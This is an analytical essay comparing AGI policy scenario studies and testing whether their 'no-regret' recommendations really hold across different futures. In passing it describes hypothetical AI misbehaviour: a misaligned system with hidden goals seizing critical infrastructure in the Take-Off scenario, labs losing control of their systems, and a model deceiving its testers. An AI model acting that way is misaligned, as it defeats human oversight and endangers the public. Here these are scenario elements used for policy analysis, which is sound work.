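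That official should also bear in mind that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of waiting a year, gains 2 points if AI is bounded and easy to copy, and loses 10 points in any other world. If *e* is the probability of the favorable case, releasing now is better only when

2*e* > 10(1 − *e*), or *e* > 83 percent.

If the two conditions are independent, the official would have to be about 91 percent sure of each. These scores are invented, but a choice that officials can't undo will generally need this much confidence. But they can start with strict export controls and relax them later, although China may use the time to build its own chip industry.

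The overlap measure also works for the same four policies. World One calls for export controls, secrecy and mobilization. World Five calls for export controls, secrecy and diffusion, so it shares two of the four policies with World One, or 50 percent, even though superintelligence is possible in only one of these worlds. World Seven calls mainly for diffusion and shares none of the four with World One. The measure is crude, because it counts Worlds Seven and Eight as overlapping completely, although the United States has to keep up with China's research in World Seven and has much less reason to pay for that in World Eight.

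### The priorities said to hold in most worlds

Sullivan and Feldman also name priorities that they expect to hold across most of the eight worlds:

- computing power, including chips, data centers and energy
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- a strong scientific and industrial base, which takes basic research and talent
- risk management
- the spread of American AI abroad
- allies and partners

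They introduce these priorities before going through the worlds, as elements of national power that most futures are likely to require. The priorities may well be right, but they didn't come from testing options against the grid.

The advice for each world supports these priorities unevenly. Allies or partners appear in all eight worlds, and diffusion and some form of risk management each appear in at least six. Investment in robotics appears only in Worlds Four and Five. Energy appears in none, presumably because every data center needs electricity and the point is too obvious to repeat. It is harder to explain why robotics would be a priority in World One, where the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage before it had built many robots.

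Even the priority with the best record, working with allies, calls for very different actions in different worlds. In World One, allies help to stop chips from reaching China. In World Two, they are uneasy about depending on one superpower and have to be persuaded that it will lead responsibly. In World Seven, allied companies help build networks in other countries. A diplomat told to "work with allies" would negotiate export bans in World One and construction loans in World Seven. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the relative importance of their priorities varies between worlds, and they are unusually clear that some policies would be counterproductive in the wrong one.

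### RAND's eight futures and three recommendations

Pavel and colleagues do not give separate advice for each scenario, so there are no lists of options to compare. But the scenarios imply quite different policies.

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", AGI gives neither attackers nor defenders an advantage. Wide deployment makes society safer because it gives people cheap tools for resisting cyberattacks. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides not to spread the technology widely. Both scenarios end well for the United States, but using one scenario's policy in the other's conditions could do serious damage.

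The effect of self-reliance also reverses between scenarios. The New '90s assumes that the United States depends far less on other countries than in the coalition future, which helps it lead. In Authoritarian Advantage, the United States tries to end its dependence on Chinese manufacturing by protecting its industries and bringing production home. That raises costs, slows growth and strains relations with allies whose economies are tied to China's.

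Pavel and colleagues include none of these contrasts in their conclusion, which lists three general implications for policymakers. The United States should invest in leading AI research, development and recruitment, and build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI. It may also need strong safety and alignment protocols whatever happens geopolitically.

The case for American leadership is based only on the favorable scenarios, and it is much weaker across all eight. Leadership clearly helps in the two futures that strengthen the United States, and in Cold War 2 it at least keeps the country level with China. It does little in The Wild Frontier, where almost anyone can copy an advance, or in Authoritarian Advantage, where China gains more from applying AI throughout society than from research. In the other three it could do harm. For example, the two powers in The Corked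 Bottle undermine a treaty because each still wants an edge, and the companies in The AGI Coup lose control of their systems because they hurry.

The last of the three is Mushroom Cloud Computing, which Pavel and colleagues label "War" in their table. They compare China, alarmed by the American lead and by restrictions on chips, to Japan in 1941, whose government preferred war to decline under American sanctions. They also give reasons China might hold back, including its nuclear weapons and its ties to the world economy, which prewar Japan lacked. So leadership wouldn't necessarily cause a war, but it can't count as a no-regret action in a set of scenarios that includes this one.

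Alliances do better but have a similar weakness. Pavel and colleagues call them crucial in scenarios that protect American interests. This is true in the coalition future, because the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain and can't restrict it alone. But in Mushroom Cloud Computing, the same cooperation on chips adds to the economic pressure that frightens Beijing. An alliance for sharing safety standards would carry less of this risk than one for denying chips to China, so the details of an alliance matter more than the general recommendation to form one.

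Safety is the only one of the three options that the paper justifies by appeal to all the scenarios, and the scenarios support this fairly well. If nobody can control AGI, the good outcomes in the coalition future and The New '90s both disappear. But safety protocols are weakest where they are most needed. In The Wild Frontier, dozens of developers apply different standards or none, and an American protocol wouldn't bind most of them.

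### Two editions of the British scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030 that handle recommendations differently. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) names three "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI models, improving skills and awareness, and strengthening international collaboration. The 2026 edition presents its cross-cutting findings as an aid to interpretation, not as "policy prescription". It tells departments to test their own policies against each scenario and look for actions common to more than one.

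The case for collaboration in the 2024 edition follows largely from how the office chose the scenarios. It deliberately left out mostly favorable ones. On its five-point scale for global cooperation, two of the five scenarios score 1, two score 2 and one scores 3. If every future in a set has too little cooperation, more cooperation will look useful in all of them. The agreement between scenarios therefore adds little evidence for the advice, though it may still be right because AI risks cross borders.

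The 2026 edition includes a more cooperative future, Augmented Growth, in which Britain and its allies have agreed on safety standards and the remaining difficulty is finding out whether other countries comply. A department using these scenarios might therefore move money from negotiating standards to verifying compliance, which it would have had less reason to consider with the earlier set.

The advice on open models changes between editions in a similar way. The scores for access and safety in the 2024 scenarios are:

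| 2024 scenario | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 |

Every scenario with wide access is unsafe and every scenario with narrow access is fairly safe, so a department that tested limits on open models would probably conclude that they help. The Government Office for Science does list openness as a trade-off, though, not as a low-regret area. The pattern doesn't hold in the 2026 edition's Take-Off scenario, where access is narrow but security is at its worst. The leading developers have stopped releasing open models, but the most advanced system has hidden goals and has gained control of critical infrastructure, which limits on access wouldn't have prevented.

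An invented policy shows what a department could learn by following the 2026 guidance. Suppose Britain considers paying for early access to the best American models:

- In Open Frontier, cheap open models are good enough for most purposes and many countries supply them, so the deal is worth little.
- In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold almost the whole market, and access depends partly on political alignment. The deal could be very valuable.
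- In Take-Off, Britain and a few other close allies get limited access several months after the US government. Earlier access would help against rivals, but it could also bring a misaligned system into British ministries sooner.

The deal's value is therefore small in one scenario, large in another and possibly negative in a third. Ministers could reduce the danger in Take-Off by asking for the right to test models before using them, which would have little downside in the other scenarios. The Government Office for Science encourages this kind of adaptation, but each department has to make the changes itself.

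### When one recommendation contains two

Authors can also combine advice for different scenarios into a single recommendation. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) considers how the AI market might develop. If a few companies dominate it, one could become too big to fail, and the government could lose its power to protect national security. In a more decentralized market, it would be harder for the government to control who gets powerful AI and for companies to agree on safety practices.

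The dangers call for different remedies. Officials might want strict competition law against a dominant company, but in a fragmented market they might want to let competitors cooperate on safety, which strict competition law can discourage. CNAS recommends guidance that would define acceptable levels of concentration and explain when companies may coordinate. That is sensible, since the government will need both. But an official with time to write only one part would have to compare the two market structures to decide which part is more urgent.

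Even a single scenario can support opposite policies, depending on how it ends. CFG gives each of its five scenarios two endings. In Plateau, AI progress runs into limits. In the first ending, open models keep prices low and make AI available to almost everyone. In the second, a final large training run succeeds after all, and a rival company releases a comparable open model. Researchers then remove its safeguards, ransomware spreads through businesses and local governments, and the major powers ban the open publication of large models. A European official who supported open models because AI seemed to have reached a plateau would be right in the first ending but badly wrong in the second.

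### How far the pattern holds

Two of the scenario sets, one by Cass-Beggs and da Mota and the other by Sullivan and Feldman, give advice for each world. In both, the advice differs considerably from world to world, and at least one measure changes direction. RAND and CNAS give advice only for the set as a whole, and it is general enough to suit many futures. The pooled lists in the first two sets look much more like this general advice than like the advice for particular worlds. Mazarr and Agachi's no-regret steps, meant to suit six different strategies, are similarly broad.

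Two sets are a very small sample. If only half of all scenario sets contained advice that varied this much, two sets picked at random would both show it a quarter of the time. The sample also favors varied advice, because authors who expect their advice to be the same in every scenario have little reason to write it out separately for each one. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gives some independent evidence that the options differ, because its players wanted conflicting responses depending on who was behind the attack.

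The changes of direction between worlds are better supported than the overlap figures. The overlap between AI Stall and Rogue ASI can rise from zero to more than half if the "no regrets" actions are added to both lists, but guarding model weights and publishing them are different actions under any reasonable coding. The table follows only four measures through the eight worlds, however, and that selection favors contrast. The worlds would have looked much more alike if the table had followed allies, risk management, research spending and cyber defense instead.

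Two analysts could reduce the doubt about coding by classifying the recommendations separately and reporting how often they agreed. It would help more if authors filled in the blank cells themselves. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would need to give 80 short answers, one for each of 16 actions in each of five scenarios, and they have already given 22.

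## Why the lists converge and what the scenarios add

Lists of recommendations could look alike because the recommended actions would help in almost any future, or because of how people write and negotiate reports. These explanations lead to different predictions, so readers can partly check which ones apply.

| Explanation | What readers should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The actions really are robust | People with opposite expectations about AI choose the same specific actions, and the list survives a new scenario |
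| The wording is general enough to fit anything | Agreement shrinks as the wording becomes more specific |
| Authors favored the actions before they wrote the scenarios | The list matches the organization's earlier advice |
| The scenarios vary too little | The list breaks up when someone adds a very different future |
| Authors leave out costs | Agreement shrinks when the actions have to fit a fixed budget |
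| Authors want advice that no faction will reject | Measures that some group strongly opposes are missing, even where a scenario supports them |

Several of these can be true at once. Testing AI models, for instance, may be both robust and easy for politicians to accept.

### Agreement between opposites

Some of the best evidence for real robustness comes from agreement between two groups who disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years. *AI 2027*, by the first group, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups jointly describe many policies as "sensible in any possible future world". These include requiring developers to be open about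 their safety measures, having independent auditors evaluate AI systems during and after training, and building technical expertise in government.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the groups' scenarios differ mainly in the long run. When they wrote the article in 2025, they all expected the world to look much the same in early 2029, so they were choosing near-term policies for nearly the same future. That shared forecast may not last. At the time, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave 2035 as his median date for AI that could do virtually everything people can. A year later, he and his colleagues expected an AI researcher better than any human one to arrive in 2027.

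The way they wrote the article also favored agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the groups together, wrote a first draft, and the others edited it until everyone was satisfied, which would tend to remove anything one side rejected. One disagreement about priorities still remains. The *AI 2027* team think other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes superhuman, so they consider it essential to solve alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI. A government dividing a research budget between alignment and other controls would have to choose between these views.

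The Federation of American Scientists reports that the roughly 80 people at its roundtable showed "strong convergence" on the importance of no-regrets actions. But the organizers had put no-regrets actions on the agenda, and people can agree that such actions matter without agreeing on which ones they are. The Federation also notes that its list of options doesn't imply that any participant endorsed them.

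The Federation produced that list without writing a set of scenarios, yet it looks much like lists from organizations that did write one. The usual advice evidently doesn't depend on scenarios. The actions may be robust enough to be obvious, or people who work on AI policy may already have had them in mind. Earlier preferences aren't the whole explanation, though, because IFP's main recommendations changed between 2025 and 2026 when it addressed a different question.

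Authors who choose between whole strategies converge less. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) describes three camps. Sprinters think AGI is imminent, marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, and skeptics compare AI to the dot-com bubble. Webster wants American strategy to align with one of them. If the sprinters are right, the United States should go all-out to acquire AGI, which a skeptic would consider a huge waste of money.

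### How general wording creates agreement

A recommendation to "improve government understanding of AI" is almost certain to win agreement because nobody argues for the opposite. Fewer people agree as the recommendation becomes specific enough for an official to carry out.

| Version | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Improve government understanding of AI | Practically everyone |
| Hire technical experts who can evaluate models | Both groups in Asterisk, the Federation of American Scientists, IFP, and Egan and colleagues |
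| Give the work to a particular agency | IFP and Egan and colleagues choose CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists leaves testing to "relevant agencies" and suggests a separate coordination hub |
| Give that agency $84 million a year | IFP. The Federation of American Scientists gives no figure |
| Let the government compel companies to provide information | Fist and colleagues favor some compulsory reporting. Egan and colleagues would start with voluntary cooperation |

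The choice of agency affects what the government would learn. CAISI tests models. The hub proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would collect threat reports and help agencies plan. It is based partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. The hub might therefore learn a lot about foreign hackers but little about why a model deceives its testers.

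The sharpest disagreement is over whether to force companies to disclose information. The Federation of American Scientists wants secure channels through which companies can report problems without fearing "unclear or punitive responses". Companies would have reason to fear an agency that could fine them for withholding information. The groups in Asterisk would make some disclosure mandatory, but they don't specify who would enforce it or what the penalty would be.

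Invented scores show how general wording can make an action look no-regret when none of its specific versions is.

| Policy | Developers cooperate | A developer hides a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | 4 | −1 |
| Compulsory reporting | −1 | 8 |
| "Improve government understanding", as readers may imagine it | 4 | 8 |

Voluntary reporting loses a point in the second world because officials take the developer's silence as reassurance when they should be worried. Compulsory reporting loses a point in the first because companies pay for compliance and their engineers stop talking to officials informally. Neither policy beats doing nothing in both worlds. But readers of the general recommendation can imagine voluntary reporting for cooperative developers and compulsory reporting for secretive ones, and so credit the recommendation with the better score in each world. A government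 would have to choose one policy without knowing which world it was in.

Egan and colleagues' plan, with its mandatory backup, comes closest to having both advantages, but it would work only if someone noticed in time that a company had stopped cooperating.

### Experiments on whether scenarios change choices

The lists could be similar because scenarios don't change what people choose. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested whether scenarios change people's judgments in three workshops on American freight transportation, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). Freight executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments, such as highways and ports, that the host agencies were considering for the next 30 years.

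Before the workshop, the experts gave their recommendations, and in the first two workshops they also rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, with a similar mix of companies and agencies in each. The experts discussed their scenario in a group and evaluated the investments again. Finally, they saw how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and gave their judgments once more.

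Experts at a state transportation department changed 189 of 343 judgments (55 percent) after considering all the scenarios, and experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69 percent). But a change in confidence alone counted as a change. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that confidence changed in 161 of the department's judgments, so at least 28 of the 189 changes must have been switches between yes and no.

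The overall result at the state department changed much less than individual opinions did. Recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249, or from 80 to 73 percent. Among the individual changes, five experts became less favorable toward cargo airports in western Washington, and six became firm supporters of investment in waterways along the Columbia and Snake rivers. Average confidence at the port hardly changed, so the scenarios didn't generally make people less sure of their judgments.

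The content of the scenarios did seem to matter. At the port, 47 percent of the judgments that changed after a single scenario became more favorable to the investment. When the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, the figure was 63 percent. Experts were also less likely to change the judgments they were surest of. In both workshops, about 36 percent of these changed after a single scenario, compared with more than 70 percent of the others.

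In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways to fund each of 13 types of infrastructure. Support for the least flexible way, paying for specific projects immediately, fell from 65 to 50 percent. Support for a more flexible way, setting money aside for regions without choosing the projects, rose from 12 to 23 percent. Someone reading only a list of recommendations could miss this change, because "invest in ports" describes both ways of funding.

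Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, which is the study's main weakness. People asked the same question twice may give different answers by chance, and a day spent with knowledgeable colleagues could change their minds without any scenarios. Random assignment strengthens the evidence that each scenario's content had an effect. But the groups themselves decided which investments were useful, so the results can't separate the scenario's influence from that of colleagues.

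A laboratory experiment with a comparison group also found an effect. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that showed either scenarios or forecasts. According to Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), which describes a seminar by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, there were 79 possible policy combinations. The researchers had identified 18 with a relatively high expected value and designed five of those to perform well across a wide range of futures.

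Both groups found strategies with high expected value about equally often. The people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose one of the five robust strategies, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence that scenarios can lead people toward robust choices more often than forecasts do. But participants also had a tool for exploring how each strategy would perform in many futures, which readers of an AGI report don't have. A plain table of worst-case results might also have had the same effect.

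In another laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players in a simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Considering several scenarios helped them switch, partly by making them believe in a new strategy. That could help a government committed to an outdated plan, although governments, unlike the players, must answer to voters and suppliers. Phadnis (2025) writes in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organizations fail to carry what they learn from scenarios into their decisions.

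Scenario authors may also consider too narrow a range of futures. They usually ask for "plausible" futures so that people will look beyond what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word has this effect. They gave 264 people, recruited online, diagrams of what drives house prices and Covid-19 deaths. Some had to give "probable" high and low values, others "plausible" ones and others "surprising" ones. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values, combining simple and complex versions of the diagrams.

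| Prompt | House prices in the UK | Monthly Covid-19 deaths in England |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths, while "surprising" produced much wider ranges. The participants weren't specialists, and guessing a number is much easier than imagining a world. Still, the experiment somewhat supports the idea that scenarios vary too little. Scenario writers could ask for surprising futures instead, or deliberately include some they find implausible, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota did.

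### Scoring options in each scenario

People can also reach poor conclusions from good scenarios. *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning* (Goodwin and Wright, 2001) warns that planners who compare strategies informally across scenarios may choose inferior ones. It proposes using decision analysis, in which planners score each strategy on each objective in every scenario and weight the objectives by importance.

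Suppose a government has two objectives for its reporting rules, early warning and a low burden on companies, and gives early warning 70 percent of the weight. In a plateau, voluntary reporting scores 50 out of 100 for warning and 90 for low burden, so its total is

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62.

The same calculation with other invented scores gives these totals:

| Policy | Plateau | Rival close behind | Misaligned AI |
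|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | 62 | 55 | 34 |
| Compulsory reporting | 51 | 51 | 58 |

Voluntary reporting scores higher than compulsory reporting in two of the three scenarios, by 11 and 4 points, but lower in the third, by 24. An official who only counted scenarios would prefer it despite the larger loss. If the two objectives had equal weight, voluntary reporting would score 70, 65 and 50 and compulsory reporting 45, 45 and 50, so voluntary reporting would never be worse. Two officials who disagree about the policy could therefore use the table to find out that they agree about the future but disagree about how much burden on companies is acceptable.

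Planners can do all this without giving the scenarios probabilities, which Goodwin and Wright consider an advantage because people's probability judgments can be badly biased. But the method doesn't settle how much a 24-point loss in one scenario should count against smaller gains in the others. The scores are also only as good as the judgments behind them, and they can't reveal a danger that is missing from every scenario.

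### The case for agreement

Convergence may be valuable even if the scenarios did little to produce it. Predd and colleagues, who hope to bring the opposing camps together, argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security system stable enough for people to build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other, so someone who cares mainly about China and someone who cares mainly about misalignment both have reasons to work on the two together.

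Predd and colleagues also look for common ground between governments. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, they think neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control of its own fate. Fudan published a Chinese version within three weeks of the original, a small sign that people on both sides can at least discuss the idea. But the two governments could share that interest and still disagree about chip exports, inspections and Taiwan.

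Broad agreement also helps a policy survive elections. Suppose a strict law is worth 10 points in each presidential term, but every new administration has a 50 percent chance of repealing it. A compromise is worth 7 points per term, with a 10 percent chance of repeal. Over three terms, the strict law is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 points on average, and the compromise is worth 7 + 6.3 + 5.7 = 19. But if AGI arrives in the first term and only that term matters, the strict law is better, by 10 points to 7. Officials who expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to compromise.

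Scenarios can be useful even when the list stays the same. Phadnis and colleagues point out that a scenario may change an expert's reasons for a choice without changing the choice. An official who knows why the government protects model weights will later be better able to judge when the protection is no longer worthwhile. A scenario can also change priorities. After reading about a theft, an official might move weight security from eighth place to first on the same ten-item list.

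Scenarios can also persuade. Wright and Goodwin (1999) argue that scenario planning can make decision-makers feel more threatened and so lead to a sudden change in strategy, which ordinary decision analysis is unlikely to do. This would help a government that had ignored a real danger, but a scenario that exaggerated a danger would be just as persuasive.

Parker, in Maven's Notebook, warns that adding details to a story can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival steals an American model, and a 30 percent chance that such a theft would lead to a crisis over Taiwan. The chance of both is 6 percent, but a vivid account of both may seem more believable than an account of the theft alone. Anyone who uses scenarios to persuade should therefore make clear that a detailed story isn't a forecast.

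### Tests that readers can apply

Readers can check how much the scenarios contributed to a report's advice, even without special knowledge of AI.

**Removing the scenarios can show whether they affect the list.** A reader can ignore the scenarios and ask whether each recommendation would still make sense, or compare the list with one the same organization published earlier. For a better test, an organization could give two similar groups the same question and show the scenarios to only one. If both groups produced the same list, the actions might still be sound, but the scenarios would add no evidence for them. Parker notes that people tend to produce fewer ideas when brainstorming together than alone, so members of each group should write down their ideas separately before any discussion.

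One test of a scenario study is whether any scenario ruled out a recommendation. Sullivan and Feldman pass this test, because they advise tight export controls in some worlds and advise against them in others. If every proposal survived every scenario, the scenarios may have been too similar, or the authors may have left out the proposals that failed. A short list of rejected measures, with the scenario that ruled out each one, would let readers see which happened.

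A reader can ask what an action costs and in which scenario the money would be wasted. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) similarly treats scenarios as a way to show where a proposed policy is vulnerable. IFP gives the cost of its plan for CAISI, but a reader has to work out when that money would be wasted. For example, if companies refused to share their most advanced internal models and no law required them to, CAISI would be paying its staff to test models that were already public. A supporter of the budget would then have to argue for a power to compel access as well, or explain why companies would cooperate without one.
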